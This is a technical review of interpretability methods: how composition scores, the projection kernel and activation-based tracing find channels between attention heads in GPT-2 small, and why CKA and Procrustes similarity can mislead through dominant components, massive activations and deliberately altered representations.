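Merullo and colleagues tested the composition score on these known interactions and found that pairs of heads that interact didn't reliably score higher than pairs that included a random head.

They then used the singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into 64 parts, and calculated each part's composition score with a later head. They numbered the parts from 0, strongest first, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of head 6 in layer 8.

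Individual parts of the heads now stood out. Part 8.6.2 of inhibition head 8.6 had a score with name mover head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6. The other three inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10) also had one dominant part each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two parts with high scores for value composition with the inhibition heads. An inhibition head in Pythia-160m, another small language model, also had a single dominant part.

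A high score shows only that the weights would allow a signal through. To test whether the model uses it, Merullo and colleagues set the singular value of one part to zero, rebuilt the head and ran the task. They measured an inhibition score, which is the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the top-scoring part of an inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, but doing so in head 7.3 had little effect.

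A drop of that size is fairly large for deleting one part of one head, since four heads perform the same function. In the reverse experiment, keeping only the top-scoring part of each inhibition head and deleting the other 63 reduced the average inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the part with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The part with the largest singular value is therefore not the one that matters most for this task, and a summary based on each head's largest singular value would have picked out the wrong part.

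The signal is a direction that encodes a position in the sentence, regardless of which name is there. When the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the output direction of 8.10.1, one sign made the name mover attend less to whichever name came first, and the other sign made it attend less to whichever came second. Random heads and other components had no such effect.

Experiments of this kind, which push activations along a direction, can change behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal between paired sentences that differed only minimally. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and made it give the other name 35% of the time. The directions found in the weights thus did nearly as well as a direction fitted to this task, which scored 111.5% and 45.1%.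 A baseline from earlier work on the problem scored −8% and 0%.

The method has two weaknesses. First, when the researchers examined key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, no part stood out, although the whole-head score had detected this type of interaction in the two-layer model. Second, the part with the highest score with name mover 9.9 was 8.3.0, which comes from a head that nobody had connected with the task, and deleting it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to do something else, since it attends much more to nouns that suit the current verb ("book" after "reading") than to nouns that don't. When the researchers added its signal artificially, the name mover's attention to the same words rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and inconsistently. A high score is a good reason to investigate a connection, but it isn't enough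 to determine the connection's function.

### Why one shared direction barely moves the score

The failure of the whole-head score follows from its formula. M is the sum of its parts σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and the input directions vᵢ are perpendicular, so the squared Frobenius norm of LM is the sum of σᵢ²|Luᵢ|². Dividing by F(L)² and F(M)² shows that the squared score of a head is exactly the average of the squared scores of its parts, weighted by σᵢ². One high-scoring part is therefore averaged with 63 others, and it counts for less when its σᵢ is small.

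To see how much difference one channel makes, suppose two heads each have 64 singular values equal to 1 in a 768-dimensional residual stream.

1. Each matrix has a Frobenius norm of √64 = 8, so the denominator of the score is 64.
2. The squared numerator is the sum of squared cosines between the subspace that the earlier head writes to and the subspace that the later head reads from. For random subspaces this averages 64 × 64/768 = 5.33, and the score is √5.33/64, or about 0.036.
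3. Now let the heads share one direction exactly. It adds 1 to the sum. The other 63 directions on each side lie at random in the remaining 767 dimensions and add 63 × 63/767 = 5.17. The sum is 6.17 and the score is about 0.039.

| Quantity | By chance | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared cosines | 5.33 | 6.17 |
| Composition score of the two heads | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Composition score of the shared part alone | 0.036 | 0.125 |

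A perfect channel raises the whole-head score by 8%. Splitting the earlier head makes the same channel stand out by a factor of 3.5.

Even so, an 8% rise would be easy to detect if the heads were otherwise random. The sum of squared cosines has a standard deviation of 0.108 under the formula that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive for random subspaces. The shared direction raises the sum by 0.84, nearly eight standard deviations.

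Signals are harder to detect between trained heads. Their singular values are unequal, and the weighting by σᵢ² shrinks the contribution of a channel like 7.9.6, which is only the seventh-strongest part of its head. The alignment may also be imperfect, and a direction shared at a cosine of 0.5 adds only 0.25 to the sum. Probably most important, trained heads overlap for reasons unrelated to a particular signal, such as directions of the residual stream that many heads use. This makes the background overlap vary much more from pair to pair than it does for random subspaces, so a rise of 8% can easily go unnoticed. Comparing the 64 parts of one head with each other avoids some of the problem, because they are all measured against the same later head.

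### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues compare whole heads by the overlap between their subspaces, ignoring how strongly each head reads or writes along each direction. Their projection kernel is the sum of squared cosines in the table above (the mean squared cosine times 64). For query composition, it compares the subspace that the earlier head's output matrix writes to with the subspace that the later head's query matrix reads from. The composition score for the same pair also depends on the earlier head's value matrix and the later head's key matrix, because both are factors of the matrices it multiplies.

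In a wiring diagram of the top 20 pairs for each type of composition, the projection kernel connects inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers, as expected. It also connects previous-token heads to induction heads. Under the composition score, the connections from 8.10 are missing even from the top 30, and many links run from very early layers to very late ones. The projection kernel's top 30 also lacks the known links from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the inhibition heads.

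The two approaches succeed on different channels. The projection kernel detected key composition between previous-token and induction heads, where splitting into parts had found nothing that stood out. The amount of information each channel carries plausibly explains the difference. An inhibition head needs to send only "first name" or "second name", for which one direction is enough. A previous-token head has to send which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions. The projection kernel sums over all the angles, so it suits an overlap spread across many directions but can miss a channel that uses only one.

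Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs by each measure and checked to what extent the 36 labeled heads made up the top of each ranking. The results below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads have labels. "Simple composition score" is the same formula applied directly to matrices such as the output and query matrices.

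| Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Simple composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The composition score does no better than chance for queries and values. The projection kernel is clearly the best measure for queries and keys, but it ranks fourth for values, where Procrustes similarity is best.

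That last result casts doubt on the benchmark more than on the projection kernel. In this comparison, Procrustes similarity first rotates one head's weights within the residual stream to fit the other's as well as possible, and the version of CKA used here gives the same value after any such rotation. If someone rotated the directions that one head writes to until they were perpendicular to everything the other head reads, neither measure would change. They can't detect whether two heads share directions, and yet they came first and second for values. (This version of Procrustes similarity also falls when the two matrices differ in overall size, and the size of the OV matrices in GPT-2 small grows with depth, so it may partly detect heads from similar layers.)

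The benchmark allows this because a measure's score depends on whether its high-ranking pairs contain labelled heads, not on whether the two heads in a pair interact. A measure can score well by favouring, for whatever reason, the sort of head that researchers have labelled.

A second benchmark compares weights of the same type, such as the queries of two heads, and tests whether heads of the same class score as similar. The projection kernel again has the highest average across the seven classes, at 0.047, compared with 0.038 for Procrustes similarity and 0.013 for the composition score. Most of the projection kernel's total comes from induction heads, where it scores 0.229. Without that class, its average would be about 0.017, and Procrustes similarity would lead with about 0.041. That lead would come mainly from name movers and negative name movers, which together supply four pairs of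 heads, so there is too little data to rank the measures with confidence.

### Agreement at the top of the list

The projection kernel and the composition score agree well over all pairs, with rank correlations of 0.885 for queries, 0.844 for keys and 0.866 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to −0.251, −0.109 and 0.186.

Selecting the top pairs causes part of this fall. A pair that qualifies on one measure needn't be high on the other, which weakens the correlation among those selected. For two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.88, picking the top 3% on either would lower it to about 0.25. The observed values are lower still, so some of the disagreement among the top pairs is real. A researcher who reports only the top 20 pairs would get very different lists from the two measures, despite the high overall correlation.

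The composition score also depends on how the weights are stored, so loading the same model in two ways can produce mostly different diagrams of its connections. TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use, simplifies a model's weights by default when it loads them. It merges the scaling step of layer normalisation into the matrices that read from the residual stream. It also strips the matrices that write to the stream of a component that layer normalisation would discard anyway. Neither change affects the model's output. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that 57 of the 60 links in the projection kernel's wiring diagram remained after this simplification. For the composition score, they report that only 18 of 60 remained, although their counts for the three types of composition add up to 16.

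Stability is a reasonable minimum requirement for a measure, though it doesn't make the measure right. It also makes surprising results from the projection kernel more credible. One such result is that head 4.7 (L4H7 in the paper) is a hub. Its value subspace has the largest overlap with what an earlier head writes more often than any other later head's does, when each case is weighted by the size of the overlap. Head 4.7 also ranks first as a source for the keys of later heads.

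Head 4.7 turned out to be an identity head, which attends mostly to its own position. Such a head moves little information between positions and acts more like an additional linear step at each one. On sequences of random tokens, its average attention to its own position was 0.358, compared with 0.966 for head 0.3, the clearest identity head. Head 4.7 could therefore be a relay that gathers what earlier heads have written and passes it on. Nobody has yet shown that the model uses it this way, for example by deleting the head. The hub ranking also doesn't correct for how many earlier or later heads are available at each depth.

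Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model. Twenty-four of the 36 labels come from the study of indirect objects and the other 12 from attention patterns on repeated random tokens, so a measure gets no credit for finding heads with other functions. Each head also has only one label, although head 10.7, for example, behaves as both a negative name mover and an induction head. The scores are also harder to apply to many current models, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. As Merullo and colleagues note, these models have no single QK matrix from which to calculate the composition score.

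### Channels on actual prompts

The weight-based scores treat every input direction as equally likely, so they don't account for how often or how strongly the model writes along each direction.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, analyze activations as well as weights. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for two tokens with activation vectors x and y is the sum over k of σₖ(x · uₖ)(vₖ · y), where uₖ, vₖ and σₖ come from the singular value decomposition of the head's QK matrix. The sum has 64 terms in GPT-2 small. A term is large only if σₖ is large, x has a substantial component along uₖ, and y has one along vₖ.

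On 256 indirect-object prompts, most terms were small or cancelled out. The researchers discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less, which usually left 20 or fewer and often only two or three. This small number is weaker evidence than it looks, since 64 random positive and negative numbers would also mostly cancel and often leave just a handful under this rule. Tracing the remaining directions back to earlier heads was more informative, as the heads found this way generally included ones already known to work with the later head. The relevant directions also changed with the input, which no fixed score for a pair of heads can reflect.

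Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, define the idea causally. When a head attends to a token, they look for the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of earlier components, such that the head wouldn't have attended to that token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. The head converts scores into shares non-linearly, which makes it hard to divide credit among directions. They therefore break down "relative attention", the share that goes to one token minus the average share of the others, over the singular directions, as they explain in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a summary of the same work.

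The subspaces were consistently small, and altering the signals in them affected task performance even though the full activation vectors kept almost the same direction. The method needs only one run of the model per prompt, and its circuits perform comparably to those reported earlier. It also revealed signals that make heads attend to an uninformative token when they have nothing to contribute. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the method and obtains less noisy circuits, in which many signals have a short description in plain language.

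In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) give every singular direction of every attention head and MLP a weight between 0 and 1, then train these weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original with as few active directions as possible. On the indirect-object task, only a small subset of the directions in the name-mover heads mattered. They interpret these directions as several overlapping functions within one head. If that is right, a single score for a pair of heads mixes separate channels even when both heads have a clear label.

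## Why many layers of large image networks looked alike under CKA

CKA became the usual measure for comparing layers after it outperformed other measures on a matching test in 2019. The next year, it gave nearly perfect similarity scores between layers across long stretches of large image networks. The high scores came mostly from a single principal component produced by a few unusual images. Many language models have an even stronger component of this kind, which can also inflate their CKA scores.

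### The layer-matching test

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks shared the same ten-layer design and differed only in their random starting weights. The paper then matched each layer of one network to the most similar layer in another. A good similarity measure should pick the layer at the same depth.

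| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Numerator of CKA alone | 22.2% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| Mean CCA correlation | 1.4% |

Linear regression here measures the share of one layer's variance that a linear function of the other layer can reproduce. Variants of CCA that drop minor directions or give them less weight scored between 9.9% and 15.1%, while guessing would score roughly 10%.

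The CCA measures may have failed because the layers had different widths, and a very wide layer can score high by chance against any other layer. In transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every measure passed the test, and mean squared CCA did slightly better than most.

The test only required the right layer to have the highest score, so it didn't establish what a score of 0.98 between two layers means. Another experiment in the paper suggested that a high score can mean the layers add little. When the researchers made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, more than half of it had high CKA with the last layer, and a simple classifier trained on each layer's activations stopped improving less than halfway through.

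### A block of similar layers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, applied CKA to larger networks. They used residual networks, in which each small group of layers adds its output to a running total, as in the residual stream of a transformer. Their CIFAR-10 networks had 32 to 164 layers at the standard width, or 14 to 38 layers at up to ten times that width. They trained ten of each from different random starts, computed linear CKA for every pair of layers within a network, and plotted the results as heat maps.

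The maps of small networks showed a fine grid, because running totals resemble each other more than they resemble the steps in between. The maps of very deep or very wide networks also had a large bright square, mostly in the last two thirds of the network, where almost every layer had very high CKA with every other. The researchers called this the block structure. It appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied. Smaller networks also developed it when trained on less data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its training data.

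Three measurements pointed to the cause:

- Inside the block, the first principal component held a large share of each layer's variance. Outside it, and in networks without a block, the share was small.
- A heat map of the squared cosine between the layers' first components showed nearly the same square as the CKA map.
- When the researchers removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block almost disappeared. In networks without a block, the same removal changed little.

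### How one component can determine CKA

These results follow from the earlier formula for CKA as a sum over pairs of principal components. Rescaling a representation doesn't change CKA, so we can assume both have a total variance of 1. Let λᵢ be the variance of component i in the first representation, μⱼ the variance of component j in the second, and cᵢⱼ the squared cosine between the patterns these two components trace over the inputs.

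1. The numerator of CKA is the sum of λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ over all pairs. The denominator is √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) × √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).
2. If the first components hold shares p and q of the variance, the first pair contributes pq·c₁₁ to the numerator.
3. The weights λᵢμⱼ of all the pairs add up to 1, so the other pairs have a total weight of 1 − pq. No squared cosine exceeds 1, so together they contribute at most 1 − pq.
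4. The first square root in the denominator lies between p and 1, and the second lies between q and 1.
5. As p and q approach 1, the contribution of the other pairs shrinks to 0 and the denominator approaches 1. All that remains is c₁₁, the squared cosine between the two first components.

The shares don't have to be very close to 1 for this to matter. Suppose that two layers have the same first component and nothing else in common:

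| Variance share of the first component | CKA if the rest is one component | CKA if the rest is 100 equal components |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

A long tail of small components barely lowers CKA, even when those components together account for half of the variance, as in the earlier example where CKA was 0.999.

### The images behind the component

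The block appeared in every large network, but its contents differed from one training run to the next. Layers inside the block had very low CKA with their counterparts in other networks, while layers outside it resembled theirs. The difference between runs was still puzzling, because a component that reflected something important about the photographs should have turned up in every run.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of images whose values along it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one 164-layer network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another network of the same design they had white backgrounds.

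A small group of images can produce a dominant component because variance depends on squared lengths. Suppose that 99% of images give activation vectors of length 1 in scattered directions, while 1% give vectors of length 30 in a shared direction. The 1% then account for about 90% of the variance, and the first component's pattern over the inputs essentially shows which images belong to the group. Any two layers with large activations for the same images will therefore have nearly the same pattern, however they represent the other 99%. Two training runs that respond to different backgrounds will have different patterns, so their CKA is low.

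The researchers tested this by leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values and recomputing CKA on the rest. The block vanished in all three networks, and in one, leaving out 1% was enough. They also made plain images by filling the frame with the colour of a picture's top-left pixel. In the network that responded to blue backgrounds, plain blue images produced even larger activations than the original pictures, but plain white images did not. In the other network, only the plain white images did.

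The block wasn't necessary for good performance. The researchers trained networks with a penalty whenever a layer's first component held more than 20% of the variance. This eliminated the block, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, for example from 74.0% to 75.2% for a 224-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. (The penalty may have helped for other reasons, as the researchers acknowledge.)

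### Carrying a signal and doing the same work

The block showed that many layers in a row carry the same large component. This doesn't imply that those layers do the same thing, or that they do nothing. In a residual network, a large signal stays in the running total until some layer removes it, so the layers in between can do any amount of work on smaller signals without much effect on CKA. Blocks also appeared in networks without residual connections, where each layer has to pass the component on, but even there high CKA only requires the component to survive.

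Other evidence about the layers in the block was mixed. Their units switched on and off about as often as units elsewhere, so the layers were still applying non-linear steps. But linear classifiers trained on successive layers improved little inside the block, and the 2020 study found that deleting groups of layers from the middle third of the network barely reduced accuracy. These two results suggest that some of the layers were redundant, a possibility that a CKA map can at most give a reason to test.

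The heat map also failed to show changes during training. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 passes through the data, the map changed little after the 20th pass. Yet for the first half of training, the layers in the block had low CKA with their final versions, and the images that dominated them kept changing.

### Massive activations in language models

In a language model, the rows of the activation table are usually tokens, and a few tokens can dominate it just as a few images did. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found some activations more than 1,000 times larger than the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a layer's output for a short sentence had about 40,000 activations, of which at most four were this large. They occurred in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared at layer 2 and stayed nearly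 constant until layer 30 of 32.

The model depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values didn't change accuracy. A component that is the same for every text can make many layers look alike without revealing anything about how they process a particular text.

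Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single token with a huge activation vector gives the activations a dominant direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the other vectors and the first, weighted by their squared lengths. If we project every vector onto the direction of the first, the squared projections add up to M + αR. The largest squared singular value of the activation matrix is the maximum, over all directions, of the sum of squared projections, so it is at least M + αR.

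For a text of 1,000 tokens in which the first vector is 100 times as long as the others, M is about ten times R, so the top direction holds at least 91% of the total squared length. The theorem concerns activations before centring, but centring makes little difference here because one token in 1,000 hardly moves the average. Centring would remove a large value that was identical at every token. If two layers share a component as dominant as the one in this example, their CKA is at least 0.99.

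In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the length of the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at the same depth where the variance collapsed onto few directions. To test whether this growth caused the collapse, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first MLP of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token. Without that addition, the huge vector never formed, and most of the collapse disappeared.

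### What this means for heat maps of transformers

We should expect a bright block, possibly with sharp edges, through the middle layers of many language models whenever the sample includes first tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge within a single layer and then keep a stable direction, and Sun and colleagues found that they shrink in the last few layers. A map with distinct early, middle and late regions could therefore arise from the first token alone. The regions may still be real stages of processing, since attention heads also begin to concentrate on the first token at about the depth where its activations become massive. But the brightness of the middle region is poor evidence that its layers do similar work. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the first token's vector stays almost the same from layer to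 layer, while each other token's vector differs more between layers that are further apart.

The dominant component made separate image networks look unalike because they responded to different backgrounds in different training runs. Language models mostly have their massive activations at the same place, the first token, so the component can instead make separate models look alike.

In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B had a CKA of up to 0.99, although the models score 24.5% and 82.9% on a set of maths problems. CKA varied so little between pairs of layers that it was hard to tell which layers corresponded. After the researchers removed the 1% of coordinates with the largest average activations, the best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth, and the two models' final layers had a CKA of only 0.38.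 They removed coordinates rather than tokens, so the role of the first token in this case is an inference. The models also processed short sums differently, with the answer becoming readable only in the last two layers of the larger model but emerging gradually in the smaller one.

The sample of tokens matters a great deal. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components hold 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, while other models need hundreds of components to reach a similar share. It places Llama-3-8B in the second group, with activations no larger than 40, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured enormous activations on that model's first token. The most likely explanation is that the two teams recorded different tokens.

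How alike layers look also depends on the measure. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compared two layers by taking the cosine between each token's vectors in them and averaging over tokens. By this measure, more than 15 early layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked text rather than writing from left to right, looked almost identical. Much of the similarity came from one coordinate that was large at every token. Ignoring the largest coordinate barely changed the results for Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because a single token with a huge vector counts for little in an average over 2,048 tokens. CKA probably has the opposite weakness, because centring removes a coordinate that is constant across tokens, but one token with a huge vector can outweigh all the rest. As with the image networks, some of the redundancy was real. Even without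 the largest coordinate, LLaDA's early layers remained more alike than Llama's, and they tolerated heavier pruning.

Some researchers already take precautions. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) excluded the first token after finding that averages over all tokens had a cosine of about 1.000 even for random pairs of words. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) leaves activations from before layer normalisation out of its CKA comparisons, partly because of outliers. Neither step rules out a dominant component from another source, so it is still worth reporting the first component's share of the variance beside the heat map and redrawing the map with that component removed.

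## Whether CKA and Procrustes notice changes that affect behaviour

Researchers have tested similarity measures against behaviour in two ways. One is to damage a representation, or collect networks that behave differently, and check whether the score changes. The other is to raise or lower the score and check whether behaviour stays the same.

### Deleting components from a BERT layer

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a measure should have sensitivity (it responds to changes that affect what a network can do) and specificity (it does not respond to other changes). Their main test case was BERT base, a 2018 Google language model with 12 layers of 768 units.

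The specificity test compared copies of BERT trained from different random starts. These copies make very similar predictions, so layer 7 of one should be close to layer 7 of another. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activity, placed the other copy's layer 7 further away than every other layer of the same copy. CKA did best, placing it closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same copy. Procrustes could only distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

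The sensitivity test had four steps:

1. Delete the principal components of a layer, starting with the smallest.
2. Compute the distance between the damaged layer and the original.
3. Count the damage as detected once this distance exceeds the average distance between two training runs.
4. Train a linear classifier on the damaged activations to tell positive from negative film reviews, and record how far its accuracy has fallen by then.

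For BERT's last layer, the classifier started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until only about 23 of the 768 components remained. By then, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

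When the damaged layer is the original with some components missing, Procrustes similarity is the square root of the share of variance that remains. CKA is calculated the same way, except that each component's variance is squared before the share is computed. If the variance of component i is proportional to 1/i, keeping the top 23 of 768 components gives a Procrustes similarity of 0.72 but a CKA of 0.987.

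CKA falls sharply when the first components are removed. In an experiment in *Geometric Stability*, removing only the first one lowered it to 0.27.

Ding and colleagues trained the classifier themselves, so its falling accuracy shows that the layer had lost information about sentiment, but not that BERT would have used that information.

### How well distances track accuracy

The researchers then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a correlation. In each collection of representations, they used the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. They calculated the rank correlation between how far each of the other representations was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed from the reference's.

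| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining run | Matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and pretraining run | Film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining run | Film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
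| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes has the highest average, 0.580 against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. Its lead is small and comes from consistency, since it ranks first only once but second every other time. For image networks, Procrustes and CKA are practically tied.

The fourth row suggests that the first specificity test is too simple. It uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, which other researchers had fine-tuned in separate runs to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share words without the first implying the second. The distances, computed only on ordinary sentences, partly predicted which copies would fail on these pairs. So some of the variation between training runs that looked like noise reflected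 differences in behaviour.

No measure was very useful in the last two rows, or for image networks tested on corrupted pictures, where the correlations were 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.041 for CKA.

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to 24 measures and six tests, on models for images, text and graphs (such as networks of papers that cite each other). No measure was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for graph models, while Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

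Preparing the data differently could matter as much as changing the measure. One test assessed how well the measures separated BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or wholly random labels. Procrustes scored 0.49 out of a perfect 1 when the researchers first rescaled every representation matrix to the same overall size, and 0.86 when they didn't.

### Changing CKA while accuracy stays the same

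If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But different representations don't imply different outputs, as Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey, and several papers describe experiments that produced large changes in CKA with almost no change in output.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, started with a theorem. Take a centred representation and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the activation vectors where they are (at most half), and move all the others a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

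ρ/(1 − ρ) × m²/s² × √PR,

where m is the length of the average vector among those that stayed, s² is the average squared length of all the vectors, and PR is the participation ratio of the original.

The shift becomes the dominant component, just as one component dominates in the bright blocks in image networks. CKA then depends on how strongly the original representation happens to separate the inputs that moved from those that stayed.

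A single outlier is the extreme case. After centring, moving every vector except one is equivalent to moving that one in the opposite direction, so ρ is 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier that started at typical length, CKA falls towards 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, as the outlier moves further away, even though the other 9,999 vectors keep the same arrangement.

Such a shift doesn't change a later layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues shifted the representations of a group of images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier got more than 90% of the images right both before and after the shift. A single image's representation had to move very far to have the same effect, but the massive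 activations in language models show that trained networks can produce outliers of this kind.

In another experiment, an already trained network with 85.9% accuracy was trained further to reproduce its original outputs while also producing a chosen CKA heat map.

| Target for the heat map | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First and last layers alike | 85.4% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% |
| All layers unalike | 85.4% |
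| Pictures, including a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword | 85.3–85.7% |

They also trained a network five times the standard width to have almost the same heat map as a standard-width network, which lowered the wider network's accuracy from 93.7% to 93.2%. In the network whose layers all became alike, training had moved the representations of a group of images, all from one class, far away from the rest. This is the method used in the theorem, although neither of the two training goals specified it.

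High CKA could also mislead without any manipulation. In the early layers, a trained network had high CKA with an untrained network and with one that had memorised random labels, even though their image filters looked completely different.

Test accuracy is a narrow check on whether a network's function has stayed the same, as the 100 BERT copies show. Davari and colleagues also made most of these changes deliberately, and say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. They urge particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

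*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with one another. The CKA between their activations fell, but their outputs and the gradients of their next-token loss remained very similar. In image classifiers, the gradients did change.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplicating units can also drive CKA towards zero between networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and a second network replaces one of them with 1,000 copies, each with its outgoing weights divided by 1,000. The two networks behave identically, but their CKA is 0.11 and their Procrustes similarity is 0.39.

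Noise that later layers ignore has a similar effect. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), enough such noise can lower the CKA of two otherwise identical representations to about √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions of the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, √(k/P) is 0.1.

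In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much freedom a network has to change its representations without changing its outputs. They studied networks that multiply the input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ alters the hidden layer but leaves the outputs unchanged. They used this freedom to build a network that solves its task perfectly while its hidden activations, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant.

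Most of the freedom disappears if the network must also keep its weights small. Among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the training data determine the dot products between the representations of different inputs, so any two of these solutions have a CKA and a Procrustes similarity of 1. Requiring tolerance to noise in the weights also forces representations to reflect the task, but requiring tolerance to noise in the inputs or good performance on new data does not. Ordinary training often penalises large weights, so it probably rules out many of the stranger representations, though the proof covers only these simple networks.

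### Building data that scores well

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* examines what a dataset needs in order to score well. For each neural recording from five studies of monkeys, the researchers filled a table of the same shape with random numbers, then adjusted the numbers step by step to raise one similarity score between the table and the recording. As the score rose, they tracked which principal components of the recording the artificial data had captured, and whether a classifier could read the monkey's task from the artificial data (for example, whether the monkey had to attend to colour or to motion).

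The component with the most variance appeared first in the artificial data. Under CKA, the lower-variance components appeared only when the score was already very high. The deletion formula explains why. If a recording has two components, with 90% and 10% of the variance, and the artificial data contain only the first, CKA is already 0.994 and Procrustes similarity is 0.949.

The paper converts Procrustes similarity into an angle and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which turns 0.949 into 0.795. This conversion accounts for part of the contrast between the measures in the paper's graphs. Applying it to CKA as well would turn 0.994 into 0.93, which would narrow the gap between the measures but not close it. The conversion can't change which of two datasets scores higher on a given measure.

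The missing components sometimes carried the information about the task. The researchers recorded the score at which the classifier's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real recording. For a dataset from the prefrontal cortex, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For the rescaled Procrustes measure, it was about 0.5 on the prefrontal data but 0.8 on recordings from the frontal eye field. On the frontal eye field recordings, CKA came close to 1 even though the classifier never matched its accuracy on the real data.

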